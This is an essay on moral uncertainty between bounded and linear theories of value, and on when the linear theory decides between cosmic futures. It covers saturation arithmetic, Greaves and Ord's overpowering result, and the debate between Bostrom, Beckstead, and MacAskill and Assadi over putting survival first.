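# When only the linear theory of value can choose between cosmic futures

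## Bounded value, linear value and uncertainty between them

In moral philosophy, a theory of value ranks outcomes from worse to better, and many such theories also determine how much better one outcome is than another. Theories differ on how the value of a civilisation's future depends on its size. A *bounded theory* sets a fixed limit on the value any future can have, however large it is. On a *linear theory*, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available, without limit. Someone can reasonably be unsure which is right, and the uncertainty matters most when the choice is between a small, very good future and an enormous one.

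There are three futures to compare. In the first, humanity dies out and nothing of moral worth replaces it. The second is common-sense utopia, which *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses to test intuitions about how good the future could get. About a hundred billion very happy people live at any one time, all within roughly one solar system, and they are free to do nearly anything that harms nobody else. They choose among many cultures, bargain over what earlier generations fought over, have restored the natural world and cause animals little suffering. In the third, a civilisation spreads across most of the reachable universe and uses the resources there well.

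On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach is 1, the scores look something like this:

| Future | Bounded theory | Linear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.8 | about 10⁻²² |
| An ideal society filling the Milky Way | almost 1 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 70 per cent of reachable resources put to the best use, the rest left idle | almost 1 | 0.7 |
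| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 |

The columns agree at the top and bottom because the scale fixes both ends, but they agree very little in between. The 0.8 is Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative figure. In the linear column of their table, they give common-sense utopia 0.0001, which stands in for any number slightly above zero. The far smaller figure here is one divided by the number of reachable star systems, and even that assumes the utopia uses its one system as well as the best feasible future uses each of its own.

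### What the numbers mean

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. According to a footnote in *No Easy Eutopia*, a future has value *p* if a guarantee of it is as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The score of 0.8 for a common-sense utopia therefore means that a guarantee of it is as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. On the linear theory, the equivalent gamble has only a one in 10²² chance of the best feasible future.

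The rule works only for theories that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Such a theory can compare any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Mixing the same third prospect into both gambles doesn't reverse their ranking, and neither does mixing in a small enough chance of something much better or much worse. Any theory that satisfies these axioms has a numerical value function. Its zero and unit can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. (A future full of suffering can still score below 0.) They accept that some reasonable views fail the axioms, such as those on which certain futures are incomparable, and they leave those views aside. They also separate valuing a gamble from choosing it, since a person may think a risky prospect better and still think it wrong to impose the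 risk on everyone else.

A "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution. A *near-best* future has at least 90 per cent of that value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least half. Neither threshold marks a jump in value, so moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is the same gain as moving from 0.45 to 0.55. On the bounded scores above, common-sense utopia is mostly-great but falls a little short of near-best. On the linear scores, even the ideal society filling the Milky Way falls far short of mostly-great.

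### The size of the reachable universe

The linear column depends on how much of the universe can be reached, which is limited by cosmic expansion. Because that expansion is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never get past galaxies that now lie 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. From an estimate of the density of galaxies, he calculates that it contains about 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. That is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe now. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether reducing the risk of catastrophe should be the only long-term priority, puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². If each held as many people as common-sense utopia, about 10³³ people would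 be alive at once.

These figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the limits would need to be reanalysed if the universe's expansion turns out not to be accelerating. They are also upper bounds on what a civilisation could use. Ord says 98 per cent of the matter in the region is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be useless. The exact figures hardly matter for comparing theories of value, because even with a million times fewer usable star systems, common-sense utopia would still score about 10⁻¹⁶ on the linear theory.

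### Why hold that value has a ceiling

The usual argument for a ceiling on value uses gambles. Suppose you could swap a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the common-sense intuition that no future is good enough to justify the swap. This intuition implies a ceiling, because refusing every such swap means that no future is worth more than a thousand times as much as common-sense utopia. A linear theory does not support refusing every such swap. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a gamble with even lower odds, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear theory, this gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as valuable as the guaranteed utopia. Philosophers call this willingness to trade a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one *fanaticism*.

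A ceiling also resolves the St Petersburg paradox. In this game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds one unit to the expected prize (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8). Because there are infinitely many possible endings, the expected prize is infinite, and a person who maximises expected value with no ceiling should give up any finite good to play once. If the prize is capped at 2²⁰ units (about a million), the expected prize is only 21 units.

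One simple bounded theory is bounded total utilitarianism. Add up everyone's wellbeing, then pass the total through a function that always rises and never crosses a ceiling:

*B* = *g*(total wellbeing)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the right shape. Suppose it assigns 0.8 to one common-sense utopia. Two of them score 0.976, three score 0.997, and ten come within a billionth of the ceiling. A future that close to the ceiling is *saturated*, meaning that further goods add almost nothing to its value. How soon saturation happens depends on the height of the ceiling, and some bounded theories do not saturate even at cosmic scale.

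### Why hold that value is linear

The case for linearity assumes that each large region of space and time adds to total value independently of what happens elsewhere, which philosophers call *separability*. Total value is then the sum of the value in each region. At very large scales, regions contain much the same mix of matter and energy, so twice as many regions make twice as much value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that only linear theories satisfy separability at large scales. Everyday diminishing returns do not count against separability, because a second car or coat is less useful *for some further end*. Separability concerns the ends themselves, so the existence of one happy planet does not make a second less good.

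Bounded theories violate separability, and many philosophers find the consequences hard to accept. If the ceiling applies to everything that ever happens, the value of one more happy planet depends on how many there are already. It therefore also depends on how well life went in ancient societies or goes in alien ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd that such facts should affect what is best to do today.

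Total utilitarianism, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard linear theory, but far from the only one. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that wasting cosmic resources is an enormous loss on any *aggregative* view that does not discount later times. A view is aggregative if it does not count a person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist. Welfare may include friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. Bostrom adds that a partly aggregative view gives a similar result if the aggregative part is a significant component of the good.

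On the linear theory, the value a civilisation could achieve is proportional to its resources, but it achieves little of that value if it wastes them. A future's *linear share*, *f*, is the fraction of the best feasible future's value that it achieves according to the linear theory. This share depends on how much of the available resources the civilisation uses and how well it uses them. If the best feasible future uses everything within reach, a civilisation that uses half of it and gets a fifth of the possible value from each part has *f* = 0.1. The linear theory sets no upper limit on value in principle, but the reachable universe is finite, so in practice the best feasible future sets a maximum and *f* is well defined.

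### Adding the theories together

A person unsure which of the two theories is true needs a way to choose between options. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a rule modelled on the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts. An option's total is the sum of its scores on each theory, with each score multiplied by the credence in that theory (the probability one gives to its being true). The best option has the highest total. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. Applied to theories of value, it amounts to maximising expected value across moral theories.

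MacAskill and colleagues argue that people can assign probabilities to moral theories even if moral truths are not matters of chance. Their example is a bet that pays a dollar if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit is fixed by necessity, but a person who has not worked it out should pay up to ten cents for the bet. MacAskill and colleagues also reject the simpler policy of following whichever theory seems likeliest, because it ignores stakes. With credence split 51 to 49 between two theories, a person following this policy would risk a grave wrong on the less likely theory to avoid a trivial wrong on the other.

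With two theories the rule yields a single value function, the *mixture*:

*V* = *b*·*B* + *l*·*L*

Here *B* is a future's score on the bounded theory and *L* is its score on the linear theory. Both are scaled to 0 at extinction and 1 at the best feasible future, so *L* equals the linear share *f*. The weights *b* and *l* are the most that each theory can contribute, and each is the credence in the theory times an exchange rate. The exchange rate is needed because scaling each theory from 0 to 1 does not determine whether the distance from extinction to the best future matters equally on both. Philosophers dispute how to set this rate.

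Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in the bounded theory and 0.3 in the linear one. If that distance counts equally on both theories, then *b* = 0.7 and *l* = 0.3, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, plus a negligible linear term. If the distance counts ten times as much on the linear theory, *l* rises to 3. The utopia's value stays at about 0.56, while the value of the best feasible future rises from 1 to 3.7.

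### Choices about quality, survival or both

So far each future has been a certainty. In reality a civilisation may not last, so let *s* be the *survival probability*, the chance that it lasts and reaches cosmic scale. If failure scores zero on both theories, the expected value of an option is

*s* × (*b*·*B* + *l*·*f*)

The formula leaves out intermediate cases, such as a civilisation that lasts a very long time but never leaves its solar system, though it is enough to sort decisions by what they change.

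Suppose a foundation officer has one grant left and must choose between two groups that have drafted rules for dividing up distant star systems. The grant would pay for the chosen group to promote its draft. Civilisation is certain to spread across many galaxies and live well under both drafts, but one would leave more star systems with people who use them well. This is a *quality choice*: every possible outcome saturates the bounded theory, and the outcomes differ only in how well resources are used, so only *f* varies in the formula.

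Now suppose the officer is deciding whether to pay for a telescope that spots dangerous asteroids. The telescope slightly raises the chance that there will be a future but doesn't affect what later generations do with it. This is a *survival choice*, which changes only *s*.

Other grants are *mixed choices*, decisions that change both the chance of survival and how well resources are used afterwards. For example, a campaign for permanent police surveillance of biology laboratories might make an engineered plague less likely and also make the state more controlling for as long as civilisation lasts.

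Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series to which *No Easy Eutopia* belongs, draws a similar line between Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future given survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* turns the line into arithmetic. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential) and *K* the expected value of the future if civilisation does avoid it. The gain from an action over doing nothing special is then

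(change in *P*) × (old *K*) + (new *P*) × (change in *K*)

The paper calls the left-hand term existential impact and the right-hand term trajectory impact. A pure survival choice has only existential impact, and a pure quality choice has only trajectory impact.

The paper's example of a mixed choice is whether governments should form a strong world government. This would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at every later time. If we set *K* at 1 without the world government and ignore all other risks, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05.

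## The case that the linear theory decides among cosmic futures

In the foundation officer's choice between two drafts of rules for distant star systems, the bounded score *B* is almost 1 either way. With 1 in place of *B*, the mixture becomes

*V* ≈ *b* + *l*·*f*

The term *b* is the same whichever draft the officer backs, so only the linear share *f* can make one draft better than the other. If the first draft leads to *f* = 0.6 and the second to *f* = 0.1, the first is better by 0.5 × *l*, which is positive for any *l* above zero. Suppose the officer has credence 0.99 in the bounded theory and 0.01 in the linear one, and treats the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as the same on both. Then *V* ≈ 0.99 + 0.01*f*, and she ranks the drafts as someone certain of the linear theory would. Her doubts about that theory shrink the difference in value between the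 drafts but don't change their order.

The mixture also ranks gambles as the linear theory does, because *b* + *l*·*f* is the linear theory's value function on another scale. Its expected value is *b* plus *l* times the expected linear share. Suppose a third draft is equally likely to lead to a share of 0.1 or 0.6, so its expected share is 0.35. Both the mixture and the linear theory rank it above a guaranteed 0.3 and below a guaranteed 0.4.

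So far *B* has stood at exactly 1, which it never quite reaches short of the best feasible future. Let ε be the largest amount by which any possible outcome falls short. The expected bounded score of every option then lies between 1 − ε and 1, so the bounded theory can shift a comparison by at most *b* × ε. The linear theory's ranking is safe whenever

*l* × (difference in expected *f*) > *b* × ε

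So credences don't affect the ranking unless *l* is small enough that the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. How small *l* must be depends on how quickly the bounded theory approaches its upper bound.

### How much is left at stake on the bounded theory

Suppose that one star system of good living, about as much as common-sense utopia contains, reaches 0.8 of the ceiling. Let *x* be the total amount of good living, measured in star systems. Many curves pass through 0.8 at *x* = 1. With the exponential curve *B* = 1 − 0.2ˣ, each further system closes four fifths of the remaining gap, so two systems give 0.96 and three give 0.992. The curve *B* = *x*/(*x* + 0.25) rises much more slowly, with two systems giving 0.89 and three giving 0.92.

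If the best feasible future contains 10²² star systems' worth of good living, its distance from the ceiling is too small to matter, and a future with *f* = 0.1 contains 10²¹ systems' worth.

| Star systems' worth of good living | Gap to the ceiling, exponential curve | Gap to the ceiling, slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁶⁹⁹ | 0.00025 |
| 10²¹ (*f* = 0.1) | 10 to the power of −7 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻²² |
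| 6 × 10²¹ (*f* = 0.6) | 10 to the power of −4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.4 × 10⁻²² |

On the slow curve, the futures with *f* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.6 differ by about 2.1 × 10⁻²² in bounded value. On the linear theory they differ by 0.5. The bounded theory therefore contributes as much as the linear theory to the comparison only if

*l*/*b* = (2.1 × 10⁻²²)/0.5 ≈ 4 × 10⁻²²

If the distance from extinction to the best feasible future counts equally on both theories, a person's credence in the linear theory would have to be less than about one in two thousand billion billion to fall below this ratio. On the exponential curve, the ratio has roughly 700 billion billion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. No argument in moral philosophy is strong enough to justify being that confident that the linear theory is false.

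The result depends on the curve. Suppose the gap to the ceiling shrinks only with the logarithm of the amount of good living, so that it is 0.2 for one system, 0.1 for ten and 0.067 for a hundred. The two cosmic futures then differ by about 0.0003 on the bounded theory, and the critical ratio rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁴. The officer with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 would still follow the linear theory, but someone with a credence of only 0.0001 in it would not have to. A person who holds a bounded theory because common-sense utopia seems nearly as good as anything could be has little reason to accept this curve, because it places even ten utopias a tenth of the way below the ceiling.

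### Saturation in value, not in size

A civilisation can fill the galaxy and remain far below the ceiling. For example, self-copying machines could cover every planet in the Milky Way with warehouses that no conscious being ever enters. If warehouses have no value on either theory, this future scores 0 on both, the same as extinction. The difference in value between this future and common-sense utopia is 0.8 on the bounded theory and about 10⁻²² on the linear theory. The bounded theory therefore decides the choice between them for almost any weights, even though one option is a galaxy-spanning civilisation.

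The opposite case is a civilisation that wastes nearly all its resources and still comes close to the ceiling on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on a bounded theory, scale can make up for inefficient use of resources. Suppose people settle all 10²² star systems but get only a billionth as much value from each as common-sense utopia gets from its one. They still have 10¹³ utopias' worth of good living. This puts them within 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ceiling on the slow curve, though their linear share is only one billionth. Coming within a thousandth of the ceiling takes just 250 utopias' worth on the slow curve and fewer than five on the exponential one.

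*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that if several groups divide space among themselves, one large group living well is enough to bring the whole future close to the ceiling, but only where the other groups do not produce things of negative value. If they do, and if there is no limit to how bad things can get, the same civilisation could be anywhere from fairly good to almost as bad as possible. So even if a future contains a great deal of happiness, the officer cannot conclude that it is saturated without knowing what else it contains.

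The possibility of a non-cosmic outcome can stop the linear theory from deciding, even when nobody faces extinction and most of the possible outcomes are cosmic in scale. Suppose one option guarantees *f* = 0.2, while the other gives an even chance of *f* = 0.6 or common-sense utopia, which never leaves its solar system. The gamble is better by 0.1 on the linear theory, because its expected share is 0.3. It is worse by about 0.1 on the bounded theory, because its expected score is 0.9, compared with almost 1 for the guarantee. The options are about equally good on an equally weighted mixture of the two theories, and anyone who gives the bounded theory slightly more weight should take the guarantee.

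If the chance of ending up in common-sense utopia falls to one in a million, the gamble lowers expected value by 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ on the bounded theory and raises it by about 0.4 on the linear theory. The linear theory then determines the choice as long as *l*/*b* is above 5 × 10⁻⁷. That threshold is still low, but it is far higher than the earlier ratio of 4 × 10⁻²². Real decisions nearly always carry some small risk of this kind. For fast-saturating theories, the minimum weight the linear theory needs depends much more on these risks than on the shape of the curve near the ceiling.

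### When the two theories can conflict

If both theories count the same goods, they rank sure outcomes the same way. Bounded total utilitarianism, for example, always scores a future with more total wellbeing higher, however close to the ceiling it is, and so does the linear theory. An officer who knew what each draft would lead to would therefore back the same draft on either theory, or on the mixture. For such theories, the argument from saturation is needed only when the outcomes are uncertain.

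The linear and bounded theories can conflict over gambles, because the bounded theory's curve flattens out, which makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. Compare a guaranteed linear share of 0.3 with an even chance of 0.1 or 0.6. The linear theory ranks the gamble higher, by 0.05. The bounded theory with the slow curve ranks the guarantee higher, by about 6 × 10⁻²³. The mixture ranks the gamble higher unless *l*/*b* is below about 10⁻²¹.

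On the exponential curve, the bounded theory is extraordinarily cautious. It ranks a guaranteed share of 0.1 above a gamble that yields 0.6 except for a one in a million chance of 0.0999. The gap to the ceiling is larger at 0.0999 than at 0.1 by a factor of 5 to the power of 10¹⁸, and dividing that by a million makes little difference. Almost anyone would take the gamble. The mixture also ranks the gamble higher, because the bounded value at stake is far too small to outweigh a gain of nearly 0.5 on the linear theory. In this case, mixing in the linear theory avoids an implausible ranking that the bounded theory gives on its own.

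If the theories count different goods, they can rank two futures in opposite orders, even when both outcomes are certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. Suppose the linear theory counts only pleasure and the bounded theory counts only friendship, knowledge and achievement. A universe of happiness machines might then score close to 1 on the linear theory and 0 on the bounded one, while common-sense utopia scores almost nothing on the linear theory and 0.8 on the bounded one. The saturation condition therefore fails, and the choice depends on the weights. The mixture ranks the machines higher only if *l* is greater than 0.8 × *b*.

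The theories can disagree, however, about futures that contain plenty of both kinds of good. Suppose one future devotes 60 per cent of its star systems to friendship and knowledge and 10 per cent to bliss, another does the reverse, and the remaining 30 per cent lie idle in both. The bounded theory puts the first ahead by only 2.1 × 10⁻²² on the slow curve, while the linear theory puts the second ahead by 0.5. The ratio of 4 × 10⁻²² is now a true tipping point, below which the mixture would switch from the second future to the first.

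A civilisation guided by the mixture would give star systems to the bounded theory's goods until the next system would add more value if used for bliss, and would give the rest to the linear theory's goods. With equal weights and the slow curve, the bounded theory's goods would get about 50 billion systems, or one in every 200 billion within reach. With the exponential curve, they would get about 32 systems.

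*Beyond Existential Risk* describes the same pattern in the spending of very rich people. If their satisfaction from spending on themselves tapers off, while their satisfaction from spending on moral causes keeps rising in proportion to the amount spent, then past some level of wealth every further dollar goes to the causes. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. The paper adds that the causes may be the wrong ones, and that people might use up the cosmos building endless temples to a favoured god. The mixture raises a similar worry, because it allocates nearly all of the universe to whichever theory is linear. Linearity describes only how value grows with resources, so a linear theory can still be wrong about which things are valuable.

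### Indifferent theories and outweighed theories

A theory can fail to affect a decision because it ranks all the options equally, or because the differences in value it assigns them are too small to matter. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, draws a related distinction. A theory is absolutely deflationary if it implies that no action is better or worse than any other, and Ross argues that we should set such theories aside when deciding how to act, however probable they are. A relatively deflationary theory ranks some actions above others, but less is at stake under it than under its rivals. Whether to set it aside depends on its probability and on what Ross calls its disparity, the difference between the value of the best option and the average value of the others.

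Greaves and Ord (2017) give a numerical version of the absolute case in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*. Suppose someone has credence 0.999 in a theory on which all options are equally good, and splits the remaining 0.001 equally between two theories that do rank them. She should rank the options as if she had credence one half in each of those two, because the first theory adds the same amount to every option, however much credence she has in it.

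Outweighing is a matter of degree. Greaves and Ord compare it to locking a bicycle. An unlocked bicycle outside an office probably has a less than 5 per cent chance of being stolen on a given day, so locking it is usually a small waste of effort. The owner locks it anyway because losing it would be so much worse. If locking it took an hour, she might reasonably leave it unlocked.

A saturated bounded theory that always rises still ranks *f* = 0.6 above *f* = 0.1, but the linear theory outweighs it. If the weights favored the bounded theory heavily enough, its rankings of gambles would prevail. A theory with a hard cap, on which anything beyond a thousand star systems' worth of good living adds nothing, would be indifferent between the two values of *f*. For a person applying the mixture with ordinary weights, the two kinds of bounded theory lead to the same decisions.

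Under other rules, a tiny difference in value and a difference of zero have different effects. Someone who follows the theory she finds likeliest, ignoring stakes, would act on a preference of 10⁻²² as readily as on one of 0.5. If that theory has a hard cap, the difference is zero, and she needs another way to choose. The distinction also matters for normalisation, the rule that puts different theories on one scale. Greaves and Ord mention an especially narrow version that rescales each theory so that the gap between the two options being compared is the same size on every theory. This would inflate a bounded difference of 10⁻²² until it matched the linear difference, so that credence alone settled every conflict, but it cannot inflate a difference of zero. Greaves and Ord note that rules of this kind have a formal defect, since how much a theory counts depends on which options are available.

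The two cases also differ morally. When the bounded theory is indifferent, someone who thinks it very probably true gives up nothing, according to that theory, by letting the linear theory decide. When the linear theory outweighs the bounded one, she does give something up, and whether that is reasonable depends on how much. It is hard to see how she could object to a loss of 10⁻²² on a scale where common-sense utopia is 0.8. She has a much stronger objection when the linear stakes override what the bounded theory counts as a large loss.

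### Greaves and Ord's result on large populations

Greaves and Ord reach a broader conclusion by a different route. They ask what the rule that yields the mixture recommends to a person with some credence in the total view, the theory of value behind total utilitarianism, and the rest spread over its rivals. They find that in certain choices, once enough people are involved, the rule recommends whatever the total view does, even if the person thinks the total view very unlikely and most of the rivals rank the options the other way. Greaves and Ord say that the total view then *overpowers* the others. Baker (2024) observes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the rule inherits the problem of fanaticism from ordinary expected value theory.

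The rivals include the average view, on which only average wellbeing matters, and variable-value views, on which extra people add less and less value. They also include theories that count only the people who exist now, or only those who will exist whatever we choose. Greaves and Ord assume that each theory ranks every pair of outcomes without cycles and specifies how many times larger one difference in value is than another. They also assume that an outcome's value does not depend on whether it is the actual one, and that the exchange rate between the theories does not change as the population grows. Their result then holds for any such rate and any fixed credence above zero in the total view.

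The case covers three kinds of choice. The first is whether to add one person, with a life worth living but below the average, to an existing population. Suppose everyone in the population has wellbeing 50 and the new person would have 10. The total rises by 10 however many people there are. With three people already there, the average falls by 10, so someone who gives equal weight to a point of total and a point of average has equally strong reasons for and against adding the person. With 999 people, the average falls by only 0.04. As the population grows, the average view's reason against adding the person shrinks towards zero, while the total view's reason for it stays the same.

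In the other two choices, the rivals' objections don't shrink. One is a choice between a safe course and a course that benefits the present generation but slightly raises the risk of extinction. The other is whether people alive at some future time should make sacrifices to settle other planets. The total view's preference for safety or settlement grows without limit as the possible future population grows, while any rival's opposing preference stays below some fixed bound. The total view's preference therefore outweighs the rival's when the possible population is large enough.

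Greaves and Ord check whether realistic numbers are large enough, comparing the total view with a theory that counts only people who already exist. They assume a given benefit to an existing person has the same value on both theories. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century living a hundred years each. The present generation can reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing. The expected gain is equivalent to 700 million lives and the sacrifice to 7 million, so the net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the other theory. Someone should therefore make the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1 per cent of her credence in the other theory.

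The settlement case is more lopsided. Present people give up 10 per cent of their quality of life for a century, and in return humanity settles 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years on average, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The total view then has about 100 million times as much at stake. Greaves and Ord say the conclusion would hold even with only ten settlements, each lasting a thousand years. The same arithmetic then gives a ratio of about 50.

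In the results about extinction risk and settlement, the stakes on the total view rise without limit as the numbers grow, while the stakes on rival theories stay the same. In a quality choice, by contrast, the universe has a fixed size and the linear stakes are modest, at most *l*, so the linear theory decides because the stakes on the bounded theory have almost vanished. Adding one person to a large population is a closer parallel to a quality choice, but only for that kind of change. Two cosmic futures can differ greatly in average wellbeing, so average and variable-value theories can still affect the choice between them.

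The quality argument is therefore less sensitive to the exchange rate. Suppose each theory's values are scaled from 0 to 1, with fixed weights *l* for the linear theory and *b* for the bounded one. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 is then worth at most *l*/100,000 on the linear theory, however many people the future might hold, and up to *b*/100,000 on the bounded one. A larger future no longer lets the total view outweigh other theories, because the scale stretches with the future. Greaves and Ord's proviso excludes this kind of exchange rate. The same scaling doesn't undermine the argument in a quality choice, since the bounded difference is a tiny fraction of the bounded theory's own range.

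Greaves and Ord's result covers decisions about survival, which the saturation argument does not, but it needs more assumptions. Greaves and Ord say that some readers could reasonably treat the result as a reason to reject the rule that produces it. They discuss one consequence that resembles Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of very happy people, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The rule implies something close to this for anyone with any credence in the total view. In defence of the rule, they say that most theories that rank the happy population higher do so by a modest amount, whereas on the total view the gap in the other direction grows without limit as the larger population grows.

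### More than one linear theory

The phrase "close to this" is needed because the total view is one of a family of *critical-level* theories, on which an extra person adds value equal to her wellbeing minus some fixed level (zero on the total view). All of these theories are linear in the number of people, so none comes to dominate the others as the population grows. Greaves and Ord show that credence spread over several of them works like credence in a single one, whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. For example, 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a theory with a critical level of 10 is equivalent to 50 per cent in a theory with a critical level of 2. A universe full of people with wellbeing 1 would then count as bad, and worse the larger it was. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose that future people would be better off than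 that.

Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious theory would oppose the total view ever more strongly as the population grows. Rozendal (2019), in the philosophy master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that *asymmetric* views do. These views give suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness, though the moderate versions still give happiness some weight. Rozendal asks whether nineteen happy lives could make up for one life of immense suffering. Suppose the happy lives are each worth +1 and the miserable one −1. The group is then worth 18 on the total view, but −11 on an asymmetric view that multiplies suffering by 30. Copying the group a billion times multiplies both figures by a billion, so neither theory overpowers the other.

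The claim that credences make no difference therefore applies between a saturated bounded theory and a linear one, but not between linear theories. Suppose a unit of happiness counts the same on the total view and this asymmetric view. A person who splits her credence equally between them should value each group of twenty at 3.5 and want as many such groups as the universe can hold. If she instead has two thirds of her credence on the asymmetric view, she should value each group at about −1.3 and want none.

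## The case for survival first, and decisions that mix survival with quality

Two cosmic futures both get the full bounded weight *b*, so only the linear theory can choose between them. Extinction gets nothing on either theory, so *b* matters again, and may matter a lot, when the foundation officer turns from rules for distant star systems to her asteroid telescope. But the best-known argument for putting survival first doesn't rely on *b*.

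### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second that we delay settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second. If computers can run human minds, it is about 10²⁹. Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians should still make reducing existential risk, rather than developing technology as fast as possible, "priority number one, two, three and four". His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

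Bostrom finds the case for putting survival first weaker on some other theories. If someone cares only about people alive now, and expects none of them to live long enough to benefit from space settlement, then to her extinction means the loss of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it very important but not overriding.

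Bostrom later condensed his argument into a rule of thumb called *Maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The original argument compares safety with speed but leaves out quality, and Beckstead (2013) bases his objection on this omission in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Curing a child's blindness has an immediate benefit, and it can also speed up development if the child's country grows a little faster as a result. A good deed can also cause a *trajectory change*, a lasting difference in how history unfolds. Edison mostly sped things up, because someone else would have invented the light bulb if he hadn't. The US Constitution is a better example of a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and is now hard to change. Beckstead accepts that Bostrom has plausible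 arguments for ranking survival above immediate benefits and speed, but sees no general argument for ranking it above every other trajectory change. Extinction may be the bigger problem, but the next grant could still do more good if spent on a different trajectory change.

In a reply that Beckstead printed with his post, Bostrom argues that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it, but that a principle weakened to "maximise expected good" is useless. He adds that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because getting stuck forever in a radically worse state is one. He concedes that the concept of existential catastrophe is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good than if they fall into two sharply separate groups. One reason he gives to expect separate groups is that extinction is largely all or nothing. Another is that many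 sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time.

How much this reply covers depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion unclear and surveys rival definitions, including some based on lost expected value and others on lost potential. The theory of value matters as much as the definition. Common-sense utopia is a catastrophe on the linear theory, because it loses all but 10⁻²² of humanity's potential, but on the bounded theory it scores 0.8 and is an OK outcome. Two people who both follow Maxipok could therefore disagree about whether to welcome it.

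### Are futures either worthless or near-best?

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi answer Bostrom by turning his remark about two groups into a precise thesis. They call it *Dichotomy*, which holds that the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly fall near zero or near some very high value, and that no action can move outcomes outside these two clusters. If that is true, and if people can change the odds of reaching the high cluster, almost nothing else they do for the long term matters. MacAskill and Assadi also define Maxipok precisely, as the claim that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best through its effect on existential risk alone.

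Bostrom's idea that good civilisations approach the best path would support Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi compare it to gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. They reply with the example of an immortal dictator who rules the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because he doesn't want to change his mind. His society could end up anywhere from terrible to ideal. Dichotomy could also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than nearly all the others, though MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about that.

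The bounded theory supports putting survival first more directly. Nearly every civilisation that survives and spreads would score close to 1 on it, while extinction scores 0, so the futures fall into two clusters even if no one finds the ideal society.

MacAskill and Assadi object that the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough that most futures come close to it, but high enough that the present world doesn't, because otherwise extinction would lose little value. This objection seems weak if surviving civilisations usually become cosmic. A ceiling that took a million utopias to approach would be far above the present world and well within reach of a civilisation with 10²² star systems.

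MacAskill and Assadi's objection from suffering is harder to answer. Suppose the solar system is on course to support a huge number of beings in lifelong agony. Someone could create a technology that will either make this hell ten times larger or painlessly end civilisation before it begins. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, the technology is worth creating only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, which is backwards. MacAskill and Assadi find this plausible, and conclude that value has no lower limit even if it has an upper one.

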